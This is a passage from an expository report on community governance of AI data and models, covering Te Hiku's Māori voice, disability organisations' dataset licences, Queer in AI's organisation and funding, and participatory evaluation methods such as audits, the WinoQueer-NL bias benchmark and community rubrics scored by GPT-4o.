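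The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. In a separate test, 68 fluent speakers heard human and synthetic clips and told them apart 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Listeners would score 65% if they recognised about 30% of the clips and guessed the rest. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, because even if each person judged only once, guessing would produce a score this high about one time in a hundred. Some listeners were Katipa's relatives and knew her voice well, which probably raised the score. The test did not assess whether learners could safely copy the synthetic voice's vowels, although a professional Māori language evaluator rated its pronunciation during development.

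Google paid for much of this with a gift that Keegan had not asked for. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) calls the gift unrestricted and substantial but does not disclose the amount. Google took no ownership stake, and Keegan used part of the money to pay Katipa. He was grateful but said Māori could not rely on a large foreign company to save their language.

Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but to the collective from a Māori perspective, because her ancestors handed it down to her. He has not released the model publicly and wants guardianship to pass from the university to her three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. They were still discussing this in May 2026. They will need to agree on who can approve a new use, what happens if one iwi objects, and whether Katipa can withdraw her voice. They will also need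 money, because a company donated hosting and computing power for only one year.

Google worked on Māori pronunciation for a New Zealand voice in Google Maps, and its *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* names the Māori Language Commission as the first guardian of the Māori lexicon. The Commission can look after the list of words and sounds, but Google runs the app in which people hear them. By contrast, the three iwi would hold the voice model itself.

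### Three disability organisations write their own terms

Iwi have governing bodies that can hold a model, while disability organisations usually have members, a small staff and little legal help. These organisations also have reason to worry about images, because people have used AI to create fictitious influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or visual impairments. Each had assembled 400 annotated photographs to show AI developers what good representation of its community looks like.

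The researchers interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes, then taught all three leads about copyright and licensing in a webinar. In a separate one-hour session, each lead used a worksheet to build a licence. They could start from one of two Creative Commons licences: CC0, which lets anyone do anything, or CC BY-SA, which requires users to give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. All three chose CC BY-SA because they associated credit and sharing with greater community control. They then added clauses on permitted uses, bans and community values.

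| Organisation | Uses it wanted to allow | Uses it banned |
|---|---|---|
| A Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments | Research, AI training, accessibility and socially beneficial products | Modifying the images, defamation, pornography, surveillance, use without credit, and claiming exclusive ownership of derivatives |
| An organisation that gathers members' consent mainly through WhatsApp | Media, research, education and AI development; possibly commercial use | Defamation, pornography, surveillance, stigmatising content, discriminatory profiling, privacy violations and re-identifying people |
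| An organisation for people with dwarfism | Fair representation of disability and diversity | Use in the media, by for-profit organisations, in any pharmaceutical setting, or in entertainment such as wrestling and circuses |

The bans reflect the organisations' experience. The Kenyan organisation had seen people turn images of disabled people into jokes online, and many of its members are children. The dwarfism organisation had long refused requests to use its materials to market corrective treatments.

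Some of these clauses conflict with the CC BY-SA licence they were added to. CC BY-SA allows anyone to modify the material and use it commercially, but the Kenyan organisation banned modification and the dwarfism organisation banned for-profit users. A company could argue that the standard terms gave it permission. The Kenyan licence also allows AI training, which usually involves resizing or cropping images and so may count as modification. A lawyer would need to state which terms take priority and define "modify" before a court could apply these licences with confidence.

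The project used co-design. Three of the five researchers worked for Microsoft, and the organisations were paid under contracts that asked them to make their datasets open source. The organisations could decide how to open the data, but the project did not start from the question of whether to open it. The project leads made the final choices, and two of them belonged to the disability community they represented. The lead of the dwarfism organisation worried about leading that community astray. The organisation's pharmaceutical clause also covers medical research, which some of its many and varied members might welcome.

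All three leads said the workshop had improved their understanding of data governance, but the study covered only three people and did not examine how the licences worked in practice. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would comply, and who would check.

### Enforcing a ban on surveillance

Suppose a company trains software to pick out disabled people in CCTV footage, and its training data includes the 400 photographs from the organisation that uses WhatsApp. That organisation's licence bans facial recognition and policing uses.

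The organisation would first have to notice that the company had used the photographs. The company might have combined them with 4 million others, making them about 0.01% of the total, and would have no reason to announce it. If the hosting platform made users request access, the company's name might appear in a log. Otherwise the organisation would depend on published documentation, a former employee or a journalist to find out.

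The organisation would next need to prove that the company trained on the photographs, because a log can show only that it downloaded them. If the organisation had hidden a few distinctive images or captions in the dataset beforehand, it could test whether the software showed signs of having been trained on them. Such tests need access to the software and can give wrong results, particularly when the photographs are a tiny part of the training data. A court could order the company to hand over its records, but the organisation would have to pay for a lawsuit and show that it had a case.

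The organisation would also need the right to sue. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer, so the organisation should get the rights in writing from every photographer before it publishes the set. A contract claim would depend on whether the company had accepted the terms, for example by ticking a box to get access. The organisation, the platform and the company might be in three countries with different exceptions for AI training.

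If it won, the platform could take the dataset down, though this would not affect copies already downloaded. Damages might be small. At an invented price of $10 per photograph, the 400 photographs would be worth $4,000, less than many lawyers would charge to bring the case. A court order to stop using or delete the software would be worth much more. There is a precedent for deletion, though it did not involve a licence. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with users' photographs, because it had misled those users. People in the 400 photographs might do better by complaining to a privacy regulator, which would investigate at public expense.

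Te Hiku could enforce its own ban on surveillance more easily. If a customer used the Papa Reo API to transcribe intercepted phone calls, Te Hiku would know who the customer was and would have a signed agreement. It could cut off access without going to court or proving anything about training. The breach would still be hard to notice. An unusual volume of audio might raise suspicion, but someone would have to listen to the recordings to be sure, and those remain in the customer's guardianship. An agreement that gave Te Hiku the right to audit customers would help.

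Choksi and colleagues recommend that platforms log when and how people access data and let communities request takedowns. These measures would mainly help communities notice breaches. A community that wants to control a use it fears should keep the data or model on a system it controls, because a licence on a downloadable file relies mainly on users' goodwill.

### Restrictive terms and open release

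Restrictive terms can also keep out people a community would like to help. A Māori student who wants to build a reading app has to ask Te Hiku for access to its recordings, and its staff have to find time to answer. The terms also restrict careful researchers, who negotiate or give up, more than companies that scrape the web without asking.

Te Hiku states in its licence that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public tools and data. Large companies already have the engineers, computers and customers to turn a free dataset into a product. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, makes the related argument that overseas companies take the value of Māori data and then sell Māori knowledge back to Māori (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

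Large companies may well earn most of the money from open data, but small groups also benefit from open release. Te Hiku built its first speech recogniser on Mozilla's model, and Keegan and Eng used free software throughout. Māori speakers might also gain from a good recogniser on their phones, even if someone else made it, but they would lose control over it and perhaps the chance for a Māori organisation to earn money from the same service. The case for openness is stronger for software than for recordings, because publishing a program does not expose anyone's voice or family stories.

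The Nwulite Obodo licence for African language data is meant to preserve the benefits of openness for people with fewer resources. Legal scholars at the University of Pretoria led its development. Users in Africa and other developing countries get broadly open terms, while users in richer countries are expected to share benefits with the community. For example, a volunteer in Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, could start work without negotiating, but a company in California would have to offer the community some benefit.

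This takes less staff time than considering each request, as Te Hiku does, and does not require a community to predict every harmful use, as the disability organisations tried to do. But a user's location is only a rough guide to wealth or intentions. The Californian company could open an office in Nairobi, or pay a local start-up to train the model and then buy it. To prevent this, the terms would have to cover the project's funding and the finished model as well as the data. A surveillance company in Lagos might qualify for the easier terms, so a community that feared surveillance would still need to ban it.

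It is hard to find figures on how much useful work any of these licences has prevented, or how much money they have brought in. Given that uncertainty, a community has a good reason to begin with tighter terms, because it can open a closed dataset later, once its own developers have had time to build something, but cannot recall an open one after companies have copied it. Waiting is risky for a language with few fluent speakers, though, because the people who could use the tools now may have died in twenty years.

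## Representing queer people: the case of Queer in AI

To check whether an AI system treats queer people fairly, a developer seems to need to know who is queer. Most datasets lack this information, and recording it can expose people to dismissal, arrest or violence. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) adds that sexual orientation and gender identity may be impossible to measure. Some people's identities change over time, and others do not fit the boxes on a form.

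An invented example shows what a developer can miss. A social media filter wrongly removes 6% of harmless posts by queer users and 2% of harmless posts by everyone else. If queer users write 5% of all harmless posts, the overall rate of wrongful removal is:

(0.05 × 6%) + (0.95 × 2%) = 2.2%

The company would see a rate close to what most users experience, with nothing to suggest that the rate for queer users was three times as high.

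Software that guessed users' sexuality would not solve this. Suppose it guessed correctly for 90% of queer users and 90% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, 50 of them queer, it would label 45 queer users and 95 others as queer. If everyone posted equally often, the measured gap in wrongful removals would shrink from 4 percentage points to about 1.3, because most of the people labelled queer would not be. The company could correct for this only if it knew how often the guesses were wrong, which would require a sample of people whose sexuality it already knew. The company would also have a list that could reveal 45 people's sexuality without their consent.

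### Measuring without guessing

The simplest alternative is to let people describe themselves. Queer in AI, a volunteer-run network of queer people who study or build AI, does this in its community survey. According to *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023), a study by the network's organisers, every question is optional. Respondents can choose several genders, write in their own, and later ask the organisers to delete their answers.

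Self-description misses people who do not feel safe answering. In the 2021 survey, 47.7% of respondents said they were completely out, while 26.5% were out only to certain friends or family. These people were willing to answer a queer organisation, but fewer of them would probably fill in a company's form. Small groups can also disappear from the published results, because Queer in AI withholds exact figures for categories with three or fewer people, where a rare combination of details could identify someone.

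People can gather qualitative evidence without counting queer users. When AI conferences moved online during the pandemic, some chat software blocked words such as "queer" and "lesbian", and a single complaint could establish the fault. People can also examine a system's output. *GLAAD Warns AI Could Amplify LGBTQ Bias* (Ellerton, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 4 model recommended conversion therapy, a harmful and ineffective attempt to change someone's sexuality, to the parent of a newly out child. *Revealed* (Parsons, 2026), written for the British publication QueerAF, reported that 94% of AI responses framed trans people as medical or legal issues.

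Evidence like this can show that a problem exists, but it often can't show how many users are affected or whether other groups fare worse. The 94% figure also depends on the questions the investigators asked, since a question about why people are trans is likely to elicit a medical answer.

Some technical methods also avoid labels. Tomasev and colleagues suggest requiring a system to treat similar individuals similarly, so the filter might have to treat a man's post the same way whether he mentions his wife or his husband. But someone has to decide which posts are similar, and "queer" can be an insult in one post and a self-description in another. A developer could also look for any large group of users with a high error rate, without knowing what its members have in common. That might reveal the problem in the example but miss a worse one among trans users if there were too few of them.

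### The dispute over classification

Some researchers would reject any system that tries to detect people's sexuality. In 2017 researchers at Stanford trained a model on 35,326 facial images to guess people's sexual orientation. Tomasev and colleagues report that critics found serious flaws in the work, but think software might soon predict sexuality accurately from other data, such as online behaviour. Ovalle and colleagues argue that neither a person nor a machine can detect sexuality, so no adjustment for fairness could repair such a system.

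The case against building a detector of sexual orientation does not depend on whether it would be accurate, because its errors would mislabel people and its correct results would help the police find gay people in countries that punish homosexuality.

But refusing all classification has drawbacks. An institution that collects no data can more easily deny that it has a problem. Queer in AI itself criticised the US National Science Foundation for leaving sexual orientation and gender identity out of its surveys of scientists, and offered to help add the questions. A social network that ignores identity when recommending contacts may also introduce queer users to hostile strangers and make it harder for isolated queer people to find each other.

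Queer in AI therefore accepts some counting if people describe themselves and know what the data is for. In QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026), the anthropologist Mary L. Gray says the problem is "who gets to define the categories, goals, and acceptable mistakes". But even a queer-led survey needs categories to produce totals. Queer in AI's organisers sorted the written answers into categories they had chosen themselves, and 29 answers on sexual orientation and 16 on gender did not fit.

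### An organisation without a president

Queer in AI grew out of an informal meeting in 2017 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For its first two years it had a president and officers. The organisers dropped these posts because they thought queer people were too varied for any one person or small group to represent. Other reasons were the harassment that prominent queer activists often face and the volunteers' lack of time.

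Members now do most of their planning on Slack, a messaging service, in the same channels where they introduce themselves and talk about their pets. Every member can read and join the discussions in 45 of the 49 active channels, and the other 4 handle personal information. But only about 25,000 of the workspace's 133,000 messages, or 19%, were in public channels. Many of the rest may have been private chat, but ordinary members cannot tell how much organising those messages included.

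Some people and institutions have more power than others:

- **Core organisers** have long experience of running the network's activities. They have considerable influence over its programmes and discuss the rare decisions that involve private information. Volunteers who have been active throughout the previous year can join them.
- **Paid administrators** do much of the routine work. Queer in AI limits their terms to one year.
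- **oSTEM**, a US nonprofit for LGBTQ people in science and technology, is the parent organisation and controls payments. It lets one Queer in AI organiser send money through PayPal, while its own chief executive has to make every bank transfer and card payment.

The study describes no vote by which members choose or remove core organisers. MIDATA's members can replace their directors, even if few turn up to vote, whereas members of Queer in AI who disliked a core organiser's decisions would have to argue, do the work themselves or leave. Newcomers may not know whom to argue with. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that they have not resolved this tension. An annual vote to confirm the core organisers would give members more control without bringing back a president.

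By 2023 the network had about 870 members in more than 47 countries. Its 2021–22 survey drew 252 responses, 20.3% of them from people who identified as transgender. Of all respondents, 74% reported a lack of role models and 77% a lack of community as obstacles to a career in AI. The survey was also open to people who attended events or visited the website, so these figures may not describe the membership accurately.

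The organisers were also unrepresentative of the community. Women and lesbians were underrepresented among them, and the study found too little diversity in ethnicity, place of origin, caste and disability. Organising is unpaid, and 70% of them said they lacked time for it. Only 25% had received recognition for it from a boss or academic adviser. Members who can afford to work for free therefore have more chance to shape what the network does.

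Other barriers come from how Queer in AI works. All its activities require English, and its meetings often suit Europe and the Americas better than Asia. It has few contacts in the global South, especially where homosexuality is a crime. Its loose structure lets experienced volunteers start something quickly, but newcomers and some neurodivergent members find it hard to follow.

### Help with application fees

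Queer in AI's largest expense in 2022 was a programme that helps queer people apply to graduate school. One round of applications can cost over $1,000 in university fees, tests and transcripts. The programme requires little paperwork, and its volunteers do not try to judge who deserves help.

| Academic year | Most an applicant could receive | Recipients | Total aid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
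| 2020–21 | $750 | 31 | $16,689 | $538 |
| 2021–22 | $1,250 | 81 | $70,607 | $872 |
| 2022–23, incomplete | $1,250 | 48 | $40,476 | $843 |

The programme had given 160 people $127,772 by the time of the study. Only 46 of them answered a feedback survey, but their answers suggest that the money met a need. The aid let 56% of respondents take admissions tests and kept 40% from skipping groceries or bills. Most could apply to more programmes, about six more on average, though this does not show how many people won a place. About 10% said that fear of outing themselves had kept them from using universities' fee waivers.

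Ovalle and colleagues are uneasy that the money goes to wealthy universities and the testing industry. Queer in AI has used its survey results to argue for abolishing the fees, but applicants facing a deadline need the money now. The amount available to each person had fallen by 2023, when oSTEM and Queer in AI's *2023 oSTEM/Queer in AI Grad App Scholarship Application* (2023) offered up to $750. This was before the US cuts to diversity programmes in 2025.

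### Name changes and the conference guide

After a transgender researcher changes her name, old papers and citations may still carry the former one. Using it without her consent, known as deadnaming, can out her to anyone who reads a reference list. Queer in AI worked with the Name Change Policy Working Group to persuade publishers and conferences to correct their records. Most AI venues now have a procedure for this. Queer in AI also built a tool that compares a paper's references with online databases and flags author names that do not match. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs major conferences on language technology, added the tool to its checks on final versions of papers.

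The policies do not fully solve the problem. Some publishers take a long time to make corrections, search engines keep showing old records, and authors copy outdated references from their earlier papers. Queer in AI campaigned alongside others, so it is hard to say how much of the change would have happened without it.

Queer in AI's conference guide has had less success. Some online registration systems required legal names or could not display pronouns. The guide recommends collecting as little personal information as possible, asking about gender in inclusive terms and handling complaints quickly. Several large conferences revised their forms with the organisation's help, but Ovalle and colleagues report only "relatively modest adoption" of the guide as a whole. The guide also has too little advice on access for disabled people.

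Queer in AI could not make any conference adopt its recommendations, but it had some bargaining power because conferences wanted its events on their programmes. Its organisers sometimes had to threaten to withdraw those events to get changes made. This is more than the power to advise, but it works only on institutions that value the network's presence.

### The Abu Dhabi conference

In 2022, EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, met in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, where sex between men is a crime. The conference asked Queer in AI to approve its safety measures, but the organisation refused. Ovalle and colleagues describe the request as predatory inclusion and give two reasons for the refusal: the particular power that trans people faced there, and the power involved in speaking for all queer people.

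The risks would have differed between attendees. At the airport, a trans woman whose passport did not match her appearance might draw more attention than a gay man. If Queer in AI had approved the measures, the conference could have cited the approval to reassure her. But she had never authorised anyone to accept the risk for her, and Queer in AI, unlike an iwi's governing body, had no authority to accept risks for other people. Approval would also have moved some of the responsibility for harm from the conference to a group of volunteers.

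By refusing, it may have missed a chance to improve the measures. It could still have listed the dangers and the protections it thought necessary, and left each person to decide whether to go.

Queer in AI does speak up for other queer people elsewhere, as in its letter to the National Science Foundation and its campaign for name-change policies. But these policies give authors an option they can ignore. Campaigning for such options requires much less authority than accepting a risk on other people's behalf.

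### Sponsors and the break with Google

In May 2021 Queer in AI and two other groups that support underrepresented researchers stopped accepting sponsorship from Google. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) objected to Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team, and of April Christina Curley, a recruiter. The groups argued that Google had harmed their communities and set a dangerous precedent for research critical of its products.

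The decision cost Queer in AI $20,000 a year, about 17% of its new income in 2020. Donations of $33,288 more than covered the loss in 2021, but they fell to $13,711 in 2022. The break did not extend to Google's sister company DeepMind, an AI laboratory, which gave another $20,000 in 2022.

Companies provided $78,000 of the network's roughly $107,000 in new income that year. In return, they could get short speaking slots, recruiting booths and the CVs of members who chose to share them. The accounts show no sponsor with a vote, but DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple together supplied $60,000, and losing all three would have been serious. Queer in AI could afford to lose one because it had $174,000 left from 2021, enough to cover more than a year and a half of spending at the 2022 rate.

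Many members are students or new to their careers, so donations could not easily replace the companies' money. Payments are also difficult because PayPal works poorly in China, India and much of Africa, and bank transfers are slower and take more work. Whatever the network's principles, a volunteer in Nairobi may therefore wait longer for a travel grant than one in New York.

### Activity in 2025 and 2026

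Cuts to diversity programmes have since reduced funding for similar groups. SASE, a US society for Asian scientists and engineers, reported a significant fall in revenue for 2025 after losing diversity funding. A volunteer group for Black neuroscientists told The Transmitter (*We still exist*) that it expected less sponsorship for its main annual event. In Britain, National Student Pride lost long-standing sponsors, according to PinkNews' *The devastating ripple effects of Trump’s DEI attacks* (2026).

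Queer in AI probably faces the same pressure, but recent figures for its membership and budget are hard to find. Its events continued in 2025. NeurIPS (2025) named it as an official affinity group and announced a joint event in Mexico City with groups for Latinx researchers and women. Queer in AI also had a full day, 4 December, in the conference's main programme in San Diego. Sarthak Arora, one of the session's two organisers, was also one of the three people in charge of NeurIPS's affinity events, so the network had a direct connection to the conference's management. The proceedings of the 2025 *Queer in AI Workshop* contain six papers.

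In June 2026 members of Queer in AI helped to organise a workshop in Montreal at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. oSTEM was also still active and sought sponsors for its conference that October. NeurIPS (2026) again invited affinity groups to its next meeting, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, but it is unclear whether Queer in AI is taking part.

These events show that volunteers are still active, but they give little evidence about the network's finances. Workshops can run cheaply when a conference provides the room. Application aid and paid administrators, which took up nearly three-quarters of spending in 2022, would be harder to maintain if sponsors left.

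### Speaking for people outside the field

Queer in AI's members are mostly academics, students and technology workers. They share an identity with other queer people, and so offer descriptive representation, but their working lives are not typical. The organisation's best-documented achievements concern graduate admissions, conferences and names in scholarly publishing. These matter a great deal to queer researchers but very little to queer people outside research, such as a teenager whose posts a filter has hidden.

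Surveys and advocacy groups reach other parts of the population. Ellerton cites a 2025 survey by the organisation LGBT Tech in which 73% of queer adults, and 89% of trans people, feared misinformation spread by AI. According to Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026), the US advocacy organisation GLAAD has also raised concerns about privacy, automated discrimination and the suppression of legitimate speech in a report. The public did not elect GLAAD either. It has long experience of campaigning on media portrayals of queer people, while Queer in AI's members are more likely to know how a model works and which proposed remedy would fail.

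Researchers may also have different interests from the people they speak for. About 21% of Queer in AI's members worked in industry, and many others hoped for careers in AI. Refusing to work on a system could harm those careers, a risk that people outside the field do not face. Members might therefore prefer to improve a system that queer welfare claimants would rather stop. Researchers do not always favour improvement, however. Ovalle and colleagues themselves question whether marginalised communities should help companies design harmful systems.

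The Montreal workshop tried to address this distance. Its organisers planned for researchers and community members to discuss how algorithms harm queer people and how queer people already respond. According to FAccT's *Common Ground* (2026), participants could help write a position paper, and community members could add their strategies to a public collection. The organisers worked with a Canadian research chair on vulnerable young people, but 13 of the 15 organisers listed a university, research body or company as an affiliation. Anyone may contribute to the collection, though people who do not attend research conferences are less likely to hear about it.

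If a company asked Queer in AI whether its chatbot should remember users' pronouns, the network could explain how the system might store or leak them. A queer teenager might point out that her parents read the chat history on the family computer. To get both kinds of knowledge, the company could also pay a youth organisation to recruit people like her and let them answer anonymously. Neither group could consent for every user, so the company would still need to let each person turn the feature off.

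## Evaluation of AI by the people it affects

People affected by an AI system can supply examples for its evaluation, choose what to measure, or judge the results with the power to act on them. A queer teenager supplies an example when she reports that a filter hid her harmless post. She chooses what to measure when she helps the company decide to count wrongful removals of queer users' posts. She has power over the outcome only if her judgement has consequences, for instance if she sits on a panel that can delay the next version of the filter.

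A handful of people can decide what a test of AI measures. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 factual questions. About 117 of them (2.70%) came from one rater's interest in Colombian founding dates, which made the test seem to cover the global South better than it did. A model could gain points by memorising those dates even if it could answer few of the questions Colombians would want to ask.

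### An audit in 90 minutes

In a participatory audit, affected people identify and judge a system's harms. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, report on one that Queer in AI ran at EurIPS 2025, a European AI conference. Sixteen queer attendees formed four groups, and each group examined one kind of system:

- a mental health chatbot for queer young people, trained on transcripts of therapy sessions
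- a free chatbot that shows users advertisements based on what they confide in it
- a moderation system that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media
- the work of labelling hateful material to train moderation systems

The session lasted 90 minutes, including 30 for the main analysis. Each group filled in a worksheet that sorted harms into content, conduct, contact and contract. Researchers developed these categories for risks to children online. The categories describe how a system affects its users, so participants do not need to know how the model works. The table shows what the four people in the image moderation group concluded.

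| Category | What it covers | Harms in image moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What a system produces, labels, removes or promotes | The system associates queer bodies with sex and removes images of drag performers and trans creators whatever the context |
| Conduct | Behaviour that a system enables or makes normal | Users cannot see how the company defines "sexually explicit", so creators censor themselves |
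| Contact | Connections that a system makes or breaks | Queer people, especially young ones, lose places where they find each other |
| Contract | The terms on which people use a system | Creators cannot learn why an image disappeared or contest its removal, and may lose their income |

An invented case illustrates the method. A trans man posts a beach photograph that shows his chest surgery scars, and the platform removes it, which is a content harm. He starts to crop his pictures, which is a conduct harm. Someone considering the same surgery can no longer find him, which is a contact harm. The platform offers no explanation or appeal, which is a contract harm.

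The auditors then look for causes at each stage of the AI lifecycle. At deployment, the platform may have nobody to review mistakes. During data collection, the people who labelled the training images may have marked similar photographs as obscene. When the company defined the problem, someone decided which bodies count as explicit. The group considered this the most consequential decision. Even a classifier that applied a bad definition perfectly would remove the photograph. The group also wanted users to be able to report wrongful removals, which might restore this man's picture but would not stop the platform from removing other people's.

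All four groups traced harms to problem definition and data collection, and Pranav and colleagues conclude that auditors who check only a system's outputs miss the root causes. But the worksheet had prompts about every stage, such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?", and the researchers acknowledge that it may have led the groups to similar answers.

They also acknowledge more serious limits. The groups examined types of system instead of actual products, so the findings may apply widely but identify no specific fault for a company to fix. All the participants had technical backgrounds in AI and came from one conference, so it is unclear what a drag performer without that training would have noticed. Nobody carried out a conventional audit of the same systems for comparison, so the study cannot show that queer auditors find harms that technical auditors miss. The harms the groups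 found matched earlier research, which makes them plausible but also means that a careful reader of that research might have listed many of them.

A better test would have a queer group and a technical team each list the harms of the same real product, then check both lists against user complaints. It should also record how each group weighs harms against benefits. For example, the chatbot group accepted that a queer teenager who can't safely see a therapist might be better off with a flawed chatbot than with nothing.

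### From a reported stereotype to a bias score

Developers can't easily repeat a workshop for every new model, but a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for scoring and comparing models, is easier to reuse. Virginia Felkner and colleagues built *WinoQueer* (2023) from a large survey of LGBTQ+ people about the stereotypes they face. It contains 45,540 pairs of English sentences. Beuk and Spanakis adapted it for Dutch in *WinoQueer-NL* (2026).

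A report becomes a pair of sentences in four steps:

1. A queer person reports a stereotype, such as that asexual people are unhappy.
2. Researchers turn it into a phrase, "are unhappy", that fits one of 11 sentence templates.
3. They combine the phrase with an identity, and sometimes a name, to produce "All asexual people are unhappy."
4. They swap the identity to produce a second sentence, "All heterosexual people are unhappy."

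For the Dutch version, four queer native speakers checked translations of the 177 English stereotypes. The researchers dropped six, including "are snowflakes", which has no natural Dutch equivalent. In a survey, 43 queer Dutch speakers then judged whether the rest were familiar in the Netherlands. Based on their answers, the researchers removed 26 stereotypes and added 22 that respondents had experienced themselves, such as that queer people have blue hair or are unfit to be parents. The finished benchmark has 167 stereotypes and 42,906 sentence pairs.

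Only six to nine people rated each translated stereotype, so one person's answer could decide whether it stayed in the benchmark. For example, if seven people gave a clear yes or no, at least three had to say yes for the stereotype to stay.

To score a sentence, researchers use the probabilities that a language model assigns to its words. They take only the words that both sentences share, because one identity term may simply be more common than the other. For a model that generates text from left to right, the score is:

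100 × the sum of the logarithms of each shared word's probability, given the words before it

Suppose that after "All asexual", a model gives "people" a probability of 0.5, "are" 0.4 and "unhappy" 0.002. After "All heterosexual", the first two probabilities are the same but "unhappy" gets 0.001. "All" opens both sentences and adds the same amount to each, so it can be left out here. Using natural logarithms, the scores are:

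- asexual: 100 × (−0.693 − 0.916 − 6.215) = −782
- heterosexual: 100 × (−0.693 − 0.916 − 6.908) = −852

The sentence about asexual people has the higher score, so the model is counted as favouring the stereotype in this pair. A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it does so. A model that scores 50% favours stereotypical sentences as often as their counterparts.

An average near 50% can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a benchmark has 80 pairs about gay people and 20 about trans people, and a model favours the stereotype in 30 of the first set and 19 of the second. Its overall score is 49%, although it favours the stereotype in 95% of the pairs about trans people.

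The Dutch results show a similar pattern. Beuk and Spanakis tested 13 models, which scored 50.5% on average. The table gives bias scores, in per cent, for seven of the nine identities.

| Identity | Average of 13 models | GPT2 Dutch large | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 79.0 | 90.1 | 96.4 |
| Transgender | 74.0 | 96.8 | 56.0 |
| Bisexual | 59.2 | 74.6 | 52.7 |
| Lesbian | 54.6 | 77.7 | 62.1 |
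| Asexual | 50.7 | 55.3 | 49.7 |
| Queer | 40.4 | 65.2 | 12.2 |
| Gay | 37.0 | 63.7 | 5.9 |

The high scores for non-binary and trans people recur across most of the models and deserve attention. The low scores are harder to interpret. Llama's 5.9% for gay people could mean that it links them less strongly with stereotypes, but it could also reflect how common the Dutch words for "straight" are in its training data. Beuk and Spanakis therefore set no threshold for a fair model and warn developers not to treat a low score as proof that a model is unbiased. All 13 models were small, with fewer than 4 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading chatbots.

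English models averaged 66.5% on the original benchmark. The gap between the most and least affected identities was about 16 points in English, compared with 42 in Dutch. The two studies used different models and stereotypes, so the comparison does not show that Dutch itself makes the gap wider.

Queer people supplied and checked the stereotypes, but the researchers chose the format and the score. The researchers had to leave out some experiences that respondents described because these did not fit a template. The score gives a pair about blue hair the same weight as a pair about being unfit to raise children. Respondents had rated how offensive the stereotypes were, and a community in charge of the measurement might have used those ratings to give the most offensive stereotypes more weight.

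### Criteria for a picture of a guide cane

Communities can have more influence over what a test measures if they write its criteria. The photographs that disability organisations licensed to developers are examples of good representation, whereas a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, states what makes a picture good. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) developed rubrics in hour-long online workshops with 27 people. Ten were blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine came from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, both Indian states.

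Each community considered two objects. Participants looked at real and AI-generated pictures, or heard them described, and explained whether each one could represent the object to the public. They then listed the features that mattered most. The researchers turned the points of agreement into yes-or-no criteria, and an image passed only if it met all of them. A guide cane, for example, had to be a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom. It could not have a curved handle or look like a wooden walking stick, which participants associated with sighted people.

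To automate the scoring, the researchers gave each rubric to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, and asked it to check the criteria one by one. They tested it on 50 pictures of each object from five image generators. For comparison, the researcher who led the work on each rubric also applied it by hand. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o would have agreed with the researcher if it had rejected every picture.

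| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if GPT-4o rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi, a board game | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam, a drum | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam, a racing boat | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

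Most of the pictures were bad, so rejecting all of them would have matched or beaten GPT-4o's 78% to 88% agreement for every object except the guide cane. GPT-4o also passed 17% of the boat pictures, while the researcher passed none. It was good at checking whether a cane was white (98% agreement) but poor at checking whether braille dots formed a valid pattern (39%). An image generator trained to do well on this automated test could therefore be rewarded for producing unreadable braille. Newer models may judge better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but developers would need to check them against people in the same way.

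These figures compare GPT-4o with researchers, not with the communities. When researchers applied the rubrics to the workshop pictures by hand, their results matched the majority view of participants for over 80% of the pictures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same participants' opinions had shaped the rubrics. Participants also disagreed with each other on a third of the pictures.

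The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write its own rubrics. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree overlapped substantially with the community's, but its rubric for the drum omitted the black circular membrane that gives the instrument its tone, and its rubric for the braille notetaker required a visual display, which is no use to a blind person. A newer model might get these facts right, but it still could not settle what a community wants. For example, braille notetakers commonly have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille keyboard because it draws attention to tactile culture.

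Johnson and colleagues describe their method as consultation. They left out criteria on which participants disagreed, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape, and acknowledge that this could reproduce the views of a dominant group. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft Research. They paid British participants £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees, or less than £5.

### What trans and non-binary people want from a chatbot

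Google researchers used a similar mix of methods for text. In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* (Ungless, Dev and colleagues, 2025), they surveyed 120 trans and non-binary people in the United States and held five workshops with 20 experts from the community. The result was a taxonomy of harmful chatbot behaviour in five groups:

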